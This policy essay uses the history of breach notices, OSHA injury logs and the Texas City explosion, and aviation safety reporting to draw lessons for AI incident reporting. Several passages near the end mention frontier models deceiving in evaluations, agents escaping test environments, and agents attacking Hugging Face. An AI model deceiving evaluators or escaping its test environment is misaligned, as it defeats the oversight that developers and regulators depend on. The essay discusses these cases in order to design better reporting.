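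In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of ransomware attacks that are reported. They applied capture–recapture to attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022, matching police reports with the records of a company that helps victims recover and with websites where attackers name victims who refuse to pay. They estimated 138 attacks on companies with more than 250 employees and 219 on medium-sized ones, but judged their figure for small companies unreliable.

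The paper says that 41.4% of attacks on large companies and 40.2% of those on medium-sized ones were reported to the police, but those percentages match the share of attacks that appeared on any of the three lists. The police list alone has 48 of the 138 attacks on large companies and 75 of the 219 on medium-sized ones, or about 35% and 34%. Ransomware is hard for a victim to miss, but many victims of quiet data theft don't know they have anything to report, so the share of those thefts that is reported is probably lower.

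Mandiant, a security company that investigates breaches, put the median time from intrusion to discovery at 416 days in 2011 and 11 days in 2024. Part of the drop comes from better detection and part from the growth of ransomware, whose attackers announce themselves. But UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes research on notices to state attorneys general, which found that the time between attack and report lengthened significantly after 2017. If both findings hold for ordinary companies, more of the delay now comes after discovery, and a legal deadline can shorten that part.

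### From notices to security rules

Massachusetts was early to adopt a general security rule. Its regulation, in force since March 2010, requires any business that holds residents' personal data to have a written security programme and to encrypt the data on laptops. A single statute of August 2007 created the duty to notify breaches and ordered officials to write the regulation. The statute came seven months after TJX, a retailer based in the state, disclosed a breach that involved over 47 million customer records. Compulsory breach notices therefore can't have been the reason for the rule, but they may have influenced its details, because the state had more than two years of them by the time the regulation took effect.

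New York comes closer to the two-step plan. The state's Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks and insurers, surveyed nearly 200 of them about their defences before it issued a cybersecurity rule in 2017. The rule required companies to adopt security measures such as encryption and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Between January 2020 and May 2021, companies reported 74 ransomware attacks. The department studied them and found that attackers kept using the same few techniques, such as deceptive emails and unpatched software. In June 2021 it published guidance on countering them, and in November 2023 it strengthened the binding rule. One change was a much wider requirement for multi-factor authentication, in which a password alone is not enough to log in.

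In this case, officials learned from incident reports and tightened the law in about two and a half years. They had advantages an AI regulator may lack. The department already had power over the companies and a rule it could amend, and ransomware attacks are similar enough that officials could find a pattern in 74 cases. Ransomware was so notorious by 2021, however, that the department might have acted without the reports.

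The rules for pipelines followed a single ransomware attack, which on 7 May 2021 led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a system that carries fuel to much of the US east coast. The shutdown caused widespread shortages. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines, although congressional auditors had criticised its oversight in 2018. On 27 May the TSA ordered major pipeline operators to report incidents within 12 hours, and in July it ordered specific protective measures.

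The Colonial attack led to binding security rules in less than eleven weeks, far faster than accumulated notices ever have. But the TSA wrote them in a hurry, and operators objected that they were too rigid for industrial equipment. A year later the agency replaced them with a version that let companies choose how to reach the required results. With a few years of reports from pipelines, it might have avoided some of those mistakes. Incident reports could therefore improve the rule that officials write after a disaster, even if they don't prompt one themselves, which is a more modest case for reporting than the two-step plan makes.

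### A reporting law without a rule

The Colonial attack and the SolarWinds breach, in which spies used a compromised software update to enter government networks, also prompted Congress to pass the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) (SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026)). President Biden signed it in March 2022. Companies that run essential services will have to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and report a ransom within 24 hours of paying it.

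Neither duty applies until CISA issues a final rule on who must report and what counts. The agency published a draft in April 2024, then missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

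More than four and a half years after CIRCIA passed, the government has not yet received any compulsory reports under it. The two-step plan allows for a delay between collecting evidence and writing rules, but CIRCIA shows that collecting the evidence can itself require a slow rulemaking. SB 53 avoided this delay by putting its definitions in the statute, which also makes them hard to change.

Part of the difficulty is that the draft would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, as Poireault (2026) reports in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. The law tries to reconcile learning with enforcement. Reports submitted to CISA will be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the government can't use them as evidence in enforcement actions. This protection does not cover the incident itself, and a company that fails to report can face a subpoena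 and then a referral to the Justice Department.

Companies' main complaint is that they already report the same events to other agencies. About 72,000 of the organisations that CIRCIA would cover are defence contractors and subcontractors that must notify the Department of Defense. One incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). If the utility is a listed company and the attackers took customer data, it may also have to inform investors and write to residents of dozens of states. In 2025 five banking trade groups asked the SEC to withdraw its public disclosure requirement, partly because they thought it undermined confidential reporting.

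The complaint about duplicate reporting is fair, and duplication also makes the evidence less reliable. One attack may appear in four sets of records under four definitions, and an analyst who can't match them will count it more than once. CIRCIA creates a council to align the federal requirements. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to existing ones (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Meanwhile, the government is close to finishing another 72-hour reporting requirement, for federal contractors that handle sensitive information (Starks, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*, 2026). Those contractors will also have to meet security standards, so here the government is setting requirements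 without waiting for the reports.

### The missing comparison group

From 2005 to early 2012, 2,676 breaches involving 535 million records were publicly reported (The Journalist's Resource's *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*). Without disclosure laws, companies could have kept most of those breaches secret. Disclosure gave victims a chance to protect themselves, gave attorneys general cases to investigate and made data security a political issue. It probably reduced identity theft a little, at least in the early years.

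Breach notices were much less useful for deciding what a security rule should require. A few enormous breaches account for most of the lost records, so annual totals swing widely and are a poor measure of whether ordinary security is improving. Most notices also leave out how the attacker got in and which defences the company had.

Better notices would not fully solve the problem, because only breached companies file them. Suppose 60% of breached companies had no multi-factor authentication. If 60% of all companies lack it, the figure is no evidence that multi-factor authentication prevents breaches, but if only 20% lack it, the case for requiring it is strong. New York's survey could supply this comparison because it covered companies whether or not they had been breached. An AI regulator would likewise need data from outside incident reports on which safeguards developers use when nothing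 goes wrong.

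## Workplace injury records and the refinery explosion at Texas City

American employers keep a log of their own workers' injuries, and regulators, customers and head offices judge them by it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery's recorded injury rate had been one third of the industry average, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the investigation report by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board.

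### Which injuries count

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General recording criteria*, an employer must record a work-related injury or illness that leads to death, loss of consciousness, time away from work, restricted duties, a job transfer or medical treatment beyond first aid. A few diagnoses are always recordable, such as cancer, a broken bone or a punctured eardrum.

Many minor cases turn on the difference between first aid and medical treatment. OSHA defines first aid with a complete list of 14 treatments, and it makes no difference who gives them. Some examples:

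| Problem | First aid | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Bandage or adhesive strips | Stitches or staples |
| Sprain | Elastic wrap | Brace with rigid stays |
| Pain | Over-the-counter drug at its normal strength | The same drug at prescription strength, on a doctor's advice |
| Stiff muscles | Massage | Physical therapy |

This is about as objective as a definition can be, though new products still raise questions. In 2015, OSHA had to clarify in its *Standard Interpretations* that the stretchy tape athletes wear is not medical treatment. Whether a cut counts also depends on how it is treated, so an employer can keep it off the log by influencing the treatment, and better drafting can't remove this weakness.

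Other parts of the rules leave more to the employer's judgement:

- *Days away from work.* Counting starts the day after the injury. A doctor's advice to stay at home counts even if the employee comes in anyway. But if two doctors disagree, the employer may decide whose opinion is more authoritative.
- *Restricted work.* A restriction counts only if it prevents a full shift or a task that the employee normally does at least once a week. Working more slowly doesn't count.
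- *Connection to work.* If work aggravates an old injury, the Code of Federal Regulations' *29 C.F.R. Subpart C* makes the case recordable when, for example, the employee misses days that "otherwise would not have occurred". The employer has to judge what would have happened to a bad back without the lifting.
- *Contractors.* An employer records injuries to anyone it supervises from day to day, even if another company pays them. When a contractor supervises its own staff, their injuries go on the contractor's log. A refinery can therefore lower its own rate by contracting out dangerous maintenance. All 15 people who died at Texas City worked for contractors.

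The recordable injury rate is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year, or cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked. A plant with 1,000 full-time workers, who work two million hours a year, and 20 cases has a rate of 2.0. If its clinic closes five cuts with adhesive strips instead of stitches, those cases no longer count and the rate drops to 1.5. The rate leaves out deaths, which employers log separately.

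### Comparing the logs with other records

The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles national injury figures from a survey of employers' logs. Researchers have compared these figures with claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that the survey misses between 20% and 70% of cases, a range too wide for a useful correction factor.

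According to *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments Made Using Data from a Large Insurance Provider*, a study that matched individual cases in six states found that the BLS survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that kept someone off work, and the workers’ compensation systems missed over 180,000. About 69,000 appeared in neither. Disputes over whether treatments such as stitches make an injury recordable can't explain this gap, because an injury that causes time off work is recordable however it is treated.

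Comparing injury records with compensation claims probably understates how many minor injuries go unrecorded, because many workers with minor injuries receive no compensation. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* cites a national survey in which only 35.9% of injured Australian workers received compensation in 2010, compared with 80% of those who lost more than a week of work.

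*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* used capture–recapture to estimate how many injuries were missing from both of two registers. One register held 70,063 injuries and the other 44,075. They shared 31,189 cases, so together they held 82,949 different injuries, and an estimated 13,522 more were in neither. On that estimate, even the larger register held about 73% of the total.

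OSHA's own audits gave a more reassuring result, but they were unlikely to find injuries that employees had never reported. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, says that a consulting firm analysed the audits for 2003 to 2005 and found employers' records over 90% accurate. Inspectors mostly compared each log with other documents from the same employer. Interviews with workers were the only independent source, and inspectors held them in only half of the 753 audits. The audits also took place about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left or forgotten the details.

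GAO also surveyed doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialise in treating injured workers, contacting a random sample of 1,187 of the roughly 4,000 nationwide. Over a third said that employers or workers had pressed them to give insufficient treatment so that an injury would not have to be logged. The margin of error was at most seven percentage points, so the true share was very likely above a quarter. The survey is good evidence that the pressure was common, but it doesn't show how many injuries were left off the log, because some practitioners may have faced the pressure once and others every week.

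### Mistakes, fear and deliberate undercounting

Some errors are unintentional, and GAO found that the people who fill in the logs do not always understand the rules. A supervisor might leave out an injury because a nurse treated it on site, wrongly assuming that all such treatment is first aid. Mistakes can also inflate the count, as when a supervisor records a tetanus injection that the rules class as first aid. Training can correct both kinds of mistake.

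Fear of reporting can only lower the number of recorded injuries. Worker representatives and other experts told GAO's investigators that workers may not report injuries because they fear losing their jobs, being disciplined or missing out on a reward for a low injury rate. An employer that never hears about an injury can then submit an incomplete log in good faith. In Sweden, underreporting was 50% higher among workers in insecure jobs than among those in standard ones. This is consistent with fear, although people in insecure jobs may also know less about how to report.

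An employer undercounts deliberately when it knows about an injury and keeps it off the log, perhaps to hold down compensation costs or to win a contract from a customer that checks injury rates. If it leaves out a case with stitches, an auditor could find the violation in the medical file. Pressing the clinic not to stitch the wound gives the worker worse care and is harder to catch, because the log and the medical file will agree. This may partly explain why OSHA's audits found few errors while a third of practitioners reported pressure.

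### Texas City before the explosion

The accident happened as operators restarted a unit after maintenance. For over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. At one point the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack from the 1950s and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The people who died were in or near office trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the base of the stack.

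Engineers call the prevention of such fires, explosions and leaks process safety. Personal safety covers more common accidents, such as falls, cuts and vehicle collisions. A low rate of personal injuries is poor evidence of process safety because the two kinds of accident mostly have different causes, and because explosions are too rare to affect the injury count in most years. Suppose a refinery has 20 recordable injuries a year, and neglect raises the annual chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The refinery would still record about 20 injuries in 99 years out of 100.

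On the CSB's recommendation, BP set up an independent panel under the former Secretary of State James Baker to examine its American refineries. The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. These were the main figures for Texas City, from the panel and the CSB:

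| Measure | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other releases from equipment | 399 | 607 |
| Process safety tasks closed | 95% | 79% |
| Storage tanks overdue for inspection | 58 | 342 |
| All overdue inspections | 2,105 | 1,788 |

In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive. Three workers died there that year. The 52% rise in releases would have been a better warning, because refinery fires usually begin when something escapes from a pipe or tank. The total number of overdue inspections would have been misleading, because a large drop in overdue safety valve inspections hid a growing backlog of tank inspections.

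The most informative figures concerned the tower itself, where the liquid had risen above the range of the level instrument in more than three quarters of start-ups over the previous five years. Operators did not report these high levels and managers did not review them, although the computer had stored the readings. The vent system had also been involved in eight earlier incidents. BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents and left three out of its databases.

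BP also had general warnings. A 2002 study, shared with executives in London, raised "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. After three accidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, BP had told the British regulator that injury rates could give "a false sense of security". Yet one of its vice presidents said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

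OSHA made much the same mistake. In 1989 an explosion at another Texas plant killed 23 people, and OSHA concluded that conventional injury rates made the petrochemical industry look safer than the rest of manufacturing. It promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing which workplaces to inspect, and its process safety standard took effect in 1992. But from 1995 until the Texas City explosion, federal OSHA did no planned, comprehensive process safety inspections at any refinery. After the explosion it found 301 wilful violations at Texas City and fined BP $21 million. OSHA had a binding rule all along, but it focused on other workplaces because it was relying on injury counts.

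### When the count becomes a target

In 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the only safety measure in BP's bonus plan for the refinery. It had a weight of 10%, while cost control had 50%. Because the rate excludes deaths, the three deaths in 2004 did not increase it, and executives raised the site's bonus scores.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to track once people are rewarded or punished according to it, partly because they change what gets recorded. The refinery's 2005 safety plan described the site as "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences", so its low injury rate may have been partly false.

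People also shift their effort towards whatever is measured. In 2004 employees filed 48,000 observations of one another's behaviour under a safety programme that rarely looked at equipment or process hazards. The refinery's process safety manager said staff had closed fewer process safety tasks since 2003, when BP stopped counting them in the bonus formula. Budget cuts may also have contributed. This shift of effort probably mattered more at Texas City than false reporting, because BP could have learned little about the tower even from a perfectly accurate injury rate.

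### Possible remedies

The best evidence supports checking logs against an independent source. The matched studies found hundreds of thousands of missing injuries this way. In Norway, *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* used two overlapping registers to estimate the number of deaths at work, and the estimates agreed with the actual count from four registers. But deaths are hard to hide, and a second source is much less useful for an injury that a worker conceals from everyone or that a clinic undertreats.

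How well penalties deter employers from leaving injuries out depends on the chance of getting caught. Each year OSHA audited the logs of about 250 of the 130,000 worksites in its high-hazard group, or one in 520. If hiding an injury saved an employer $1,000 and only an audit could reveal it, the fine would have to exceed $520,000 to outweigh the saving. NHTSA could punish Cruise's false report because the crash was on video, but few workplace injuries are. In October 2009 OSHA started a national programme of extra inspections of injury records, according to the Department of Labor. This was sensible, because better detection deters employers more than a larger fine they never expect to pay. However, penalising employers can't bring injuries they never hear about into the records, and could give them another reason not to ask about injuries.

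Workers therefore also need to be able to report without fear, and Texas City is evidence that a written promise isn't enough. In 2004 its managers adopted a "Just Culture" policy of punishing wilful violations but not genuine mistakes. At the same time, the head of the refinery stepped up punishment to create a "culture of discipline", and fear was still suppressing reports in March 2005. The CSB recommended that the refinery and its union run a reporting programme together. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that the board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from the case by April 2025. Closing a recommendation means the board was satisfied with the response, which is weaker evidence than a measured rise in reporting.

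The CSB and the Baker Panel also wanted companies to count hazards, such as releases and overdue inspections, before anyone gets hurt. Hazards are more common than disasters and can reveal a problem sooner. But investigators examined the Texas City refinery because it had exploded, and other refineries may have had similar figures without a disaster. BP's Toledo refinery had 99 releases in 2005, more than five times as many as any of the other three refineries compared with it. A fire there killed two workers in 2022, but that is too much later to show that the 2005 count predicted it.

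Companies can also influence hazard counts. The Baker Panel found that Toledo counted each overdue measuring point on its pipes, while BP's refinery in Carson, California, counted whole piping systems, which each have many points. Another refinery reported almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found several overdue vessels and many overdue pipes. If companies pay bonuses for closing safety tasks, staff may mark them complete without doing the work. Staff at Texas City had marked start-up steps as complete when they weren't. Instrument readings, such as the level in the tower, are harder to manipulate if the instrument works and someone outside the plant can see the data.

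### Terms that AI developers interpret

AI laws rely on much vaguer terms than "first aid". Under SB 53, a developer judges whether a model's deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and whether it happened in an evaluation "designed to elicit" that behaviour. A developer could exempt more deception by describing the purpose of its tests more broadly, without falsifying anything, much as an employer can keep a cut off the log by avoiding stitches. Developers will be more tempted to do this if investors, insurers or regulators rank them by their number of incidents. A better trigger would be an event that computers record automatically, such as an agent connecting to a server outside its test environment, with auditors able to check the original logs. Regulators would also need to choose events that could lead to a catastrophe, because a developer could truthfully report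 fewer harmful chatbot replies every year while its agents escaped from tests more often.

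## Aviation accidents, near misses and the years before a rule

Workers at Texas City kept quiet about incidents because they feared punishment. American pilots had the same fear in the 1970s, so the government set up a confidential reporting system, which advocates of incident reporting still cite more than any other. Aviation also has unusually exact records of what happens after a hazard becomes known, which makes it a good field for measuring how long a rule takes.

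### A near miss that one airline kept to itself

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud, misunderstood a clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The plane hit a mountaintop, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

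The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a national reporting programme in May 1975. Because the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, it asked NASA to receive the reports as what *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* calls a "disinterested intermediary". Under an agreement made that August, the FAA pays for the system and grants immunity, and NASA sets its policy and runs it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

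The FAA may not use a report to ASRS as evidence against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, such as from radar, it can still put it on the pilot's record. But it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to ASRS within ten days, and the FAA has not found another violation by that pilot in the past five years. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it promptly.

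NASA's analysts also remove details that could identify the reporter, which would be harder with frontier AI. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, but only a few companies could have sent a report about a thousand agents escaping from a test. It would be easier to conceal which engineer wrote the report than which company it came from, though the company might still be able to identify the engineer.

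### Why the counts are not rates

ASRS received about 400 reports a month when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The increase reflects more people flying, more kinds of staff reporting, and airlines' own reporting schemes now being able to pass reports on to ASRS, rather than a 22-fold rise in danger. ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976.

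The reports are voluntary, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify them. Immunity probably skews the sample too, because it gives pilots most reason to report mistakes the FAA might discover anyway. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 reports and controllers sent 266, but these counts are weak evidence of who makes more mistakes. ASRS also has no record of uneventful flights, so an analyst can't use it alone to calculate how often incidents occur per flight.

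ASRS is much better at explaining how things go wrong. When a report suggests a hazard that needs fixing, NASA alerts the responsible organisation. It sent 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports. NASA also credits its own system with considerable input into the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distracting conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. The rule came in 1981, five years after ASRS opened. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

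### From a crash to a binding rule

Two crashes led to three rules whose dates are clear enough to measure.

Colgan Air flight 3407 stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, killing 50 people. Investigators blamed the captain's reaction to a stall warning and thought fatigue had probably impaired both pilots. In August 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to write new rules on pilots' rest and qualifications.

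TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, killing 230 people, after vapour ignited in its nearly empty centre fuel tank. The resulting rule requires airlines to make the vapour in such tanks less flammable, usually by pumping in nitrogen-enriched air.

| Stage | Pilot fatigue | Pilot qualifications | Fuel tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash to final accident report | 12 months | 12 months | 49 months |
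| Accident report to proposed rule | 7 months | 25 months | 63 months |
| Proposed rule to final rule | 16 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| Final rule to full compliance | 24 months | 0 months | 113 months |
| **Total** | **59 months** | **53 months** | **257 months** |

The table has no row for cost-benefit review because it overlapped with other stages, but it explains much of the delay over fuel tanks. Between 1998 and 2002, two advisory committees concluded that filling the tanks with inert gas would cost far more than it was worth. The FAA proposed the rule only after its engineers had developed a simpler and cheaper system. Airlines then had until the end of 2017 to refit their older aircraft. The FAA addressed part of the problem sooner, with a 2001 rule requiring manufacturers to search their designs for anything that could ignite the vapour.

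The FAA exempted cargo airlines from the fatigue rule because it estimated that the costs of including them would far exceed the benefits. A cargo pilots' union sued in December 2011, but the lawsuit did not delay the rule for passenger airlines. The FAA admitted errors in its calculation and redid it, but kept the exemption, and a court upheld the decision in 2016. Cargo pilots are still under the older, looser limits.

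Congress sped up the qualifications rule by setting a default. Its 2010 law would have required airline pilots to have about 1,500 flight hours from August 2013, even if the FAA had not finished the details. The FAA published its rule less than three weeks before that date. But both Colgan pilots had already flown more than 1,500 hours, so the hours requirement, the best-known part of the rule, would not have disqualified either of them. A deadline with a default can force an agency to act, but legislators may choose a default that doesn't match the evidence.

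Counting from earlier events would also make these totals longer. The FAA proposed new limits on pilots' working hours in 1995, never finished the rule, and withdrew it in 2009. Measured from that proposal, the fatigue rule took about 18 years. An earlier fuel-tank explosion, on a Boeing 737 in Manila in 1990, had killed eight people.

Crashes attract more attention than most hazards, so an agency's ordinary work is a useful comparison. GAO found in 2012 that the 58 significant workplace safety and health standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months to develop, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. It attributed the delays to a growing number of required procedures, changing priorities and the high standard of evidence that courts demand. More incident reports could help an agency meet that standard, but they would not reduce the number of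 procedures or keep priorities from changing.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Regulators sometimes have the evidence before most of the deaths occur. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software on the new Boeing 737 MAX that automatically pushed the nose down. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to counter this. By then it had also decided that Boeing would have to change the design.

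In early December, FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving the software unchanged. They projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, expected by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people, and MCAS had again played a key role.

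The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic majority produced, accuses the FAA of gambling with public safety. The projection implied a fairly small risk in the short term, although it sounds damning. The analysts assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years. If each flew for 30 years, the fleet would fly 144,000 aircraft-years, and the projection works out to one crash for every 9,400 of them. The 387 aircraft delivered by March 2019 would have flown about 260 aircraft-years in the eight months to the end of July. The chance of a second crash before the correction was about 3% on the FAA's figures.

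The analysts' worse error was assuming that 99 out of 100 flight crews would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. If the analysts had assumed that one crew in ten would fail, and kept the rest of the calculation the same, they would have estimated about a 24% chance of a second crash in those eight months.

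A report of that simulator test would probably have been more useful to the FAA than hundreds of reports about routine faults. The test was a near miss in a laboratory, and Boeing was free to treat it as an engineering detail. Similarly, neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act clearly requires developers to report a dangerous result that causes no harm outside a test.

The estimate also did not reach the people who needed it. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019 he had described the Lion Air crash to the committee's chair as a "one-off". The public learned of the analysis only when the committee released it on 11 December 2019, nine months after the second crash, as FlightGlobal reported.

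### Fifteen thousand close encounters near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can only recommend changes, then asked what data had existed before the collision.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that Reagan National Airport handled 944,179 commercial operations from October 2021 to December 2024. In 15,214 cases during that period, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

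People reported far fewer encounters than the radar recorded:

| Source | Period | Close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, wider definition | 2021–2024 | 4,681 a year |
| Radar, narrower definition | 2021–2024 | 26 a year |
| Pilots' reports to airline schemes | 2020–2024 | 18 a year |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 8 a year |
| ASRS database | 1988–2024 | 0.9 a year |

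The reporting fraction depends almost entirely on the definition of an encounter. The pilots' reports to their airlines equal 0.4% of the encounters under the wider definition and about two thirds under the narrower one. Neither figure is exact, because the pilots may have reported events other than those that met the radar criteria. Many of the 15,214 encounters were legal and uneventful. Controllers often let pilots keep clear of each other by sight, and a pilot who does so has no reason to file a report.

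Controllers had filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the area's airspace, but only 90 concerned close calls between planes and helicopters. Between them, the few relevant reports from pilots and controllers described helicopters flying above their permitted altitude, trouble on the approach to runway 33, and a single controller handling both helicopters and airliners. All three conditions were present on the night of the collision. The FAA did not combine these reports, which described likely causes, with its radar data, which showed how often aircraft came close. It also did not routinely add up the close encounters in the radar data to look for patterns.

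One available rate was misleadingly reassuring, partly because, like BP's injury rate, it left out the danger that mattered. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners near the airport ordered pilots to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7. But these systems don't give those orders below about 900 feet, because they would cause too many false alarms near the ground, and the collision happened at 278 feet.

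The FAA had software that scanned radar data for individual risky encounters. It flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers relied on their own judgement and looked mostly for broken rules. A helicopter on its permitted route could pass only 75 feet below an airliner descending to runway 33, so an encounter could be extremely dangerous without breaking any rule. The NTSB now wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them.

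### A rule that Congress ordered and then repealed

Since the collision, the FAA has removed the helicopter route from its charts and restricted the use of certain runways when helicopters are nearby. It also audited helicopter charts nationwide and planned to finish the necessary updates by 29 October 2026. An equipment rule has taken much longer. Aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their position using a system called ADS-B Out. ADS-B In lets pilots receive those broadcasts and see the traffic around them, but the FAA has never required it.

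- October 2007: The FAA proposes to require ADS-B Out and says that safety doesn't require ADS-B In.
- February 2008: The NTSB objects that ADS-B In would improve safety immediately, especially near airports.
- 2012: Congress tells the FAA to begin a rule requiring ADS-B In at busy airports by 2020.
- 2014: The FAA plans to issue a final rule in 2022.
- 2018: Congress repeals its instruction before the FAA has proposed anything.
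- 2021: After a collision between two sightseeing planes in Alaska, the NTSB recommends ADS-B In for air tours.
- June 2023 and November 2024: The FAA replies that its existing requirements are adequate.
- January 2025: The Washington collision happens.

The NTSB's simulation suggests that an ADS-B In system could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact and told them where to look. The warning they got, "Traffic, traffic," came 19 seconds before impact.

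The House and Senate passed competing bills after the collision. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 they agreed to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft but were still arguing over the military. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a final agreement on 7 December. The bill, which is not yet law, would also narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position, and give the FAA a year to revise its regulations on that exemption. Almost 19 years have passed since the NTSB's objection, most of them spent disagreeing over whether the equipment was worth requiring. Better reporting might have strengthened the case for requiring it, but the investigators had been making that case all along.

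### Orders that take days

Regulators can act much faster when they don't need a general rule. The FAA issued its first directive on the 737 MAX little more than a week after the Lion Air crash, and grounded the aircraft three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. After the Washington collision, it restricted the airspace at once and removed the helicopter route from its charts 44 days later.

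An airworthiness directive is a binding order to inspect, repair or change how crews operate a type of aircraft. The FAA can issue one when it finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design probably share, and in an emergency it can skip the usual public comment period. Directives work because airliners already need the FAA's approval to fly legally, and the agency can restrict that approval. The FAA also knows who owns each aircraft, and all aircraft of one type have much the same parts. The TSA's pipeline orders after the Colonial attack similarly relied on emergency powers that Congress had granted years before.

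The 2018 directive came quickly, but it repeated the mistake in Boeing's design by relying on pilots to cope with MCAS. Speed is most useful when an agency can revise its order as it learns more, or is willing to stop an activity until it understands the problem.

AI regulators have few such tools. SB 53 does not require a developer to get approval for a model, so there is no approval for California to suspend. The European Commission can restrict a model or order a recall, which is closer to a grounding, but its authority over models still in testing is disputed. A recall also can't retrieve weights that are already on thousands of private computers.

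### Rules and model releases

OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By mid-November it had also released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, about one new frontier model every two months. At that pace, OpenAI would release about seven models while officials worked on a rule, if the rule took as long as the fastest standard in GAO's study. It would release about 46 if the rule took the average time in the study, and 29 if it took as long as the fatigue rule.

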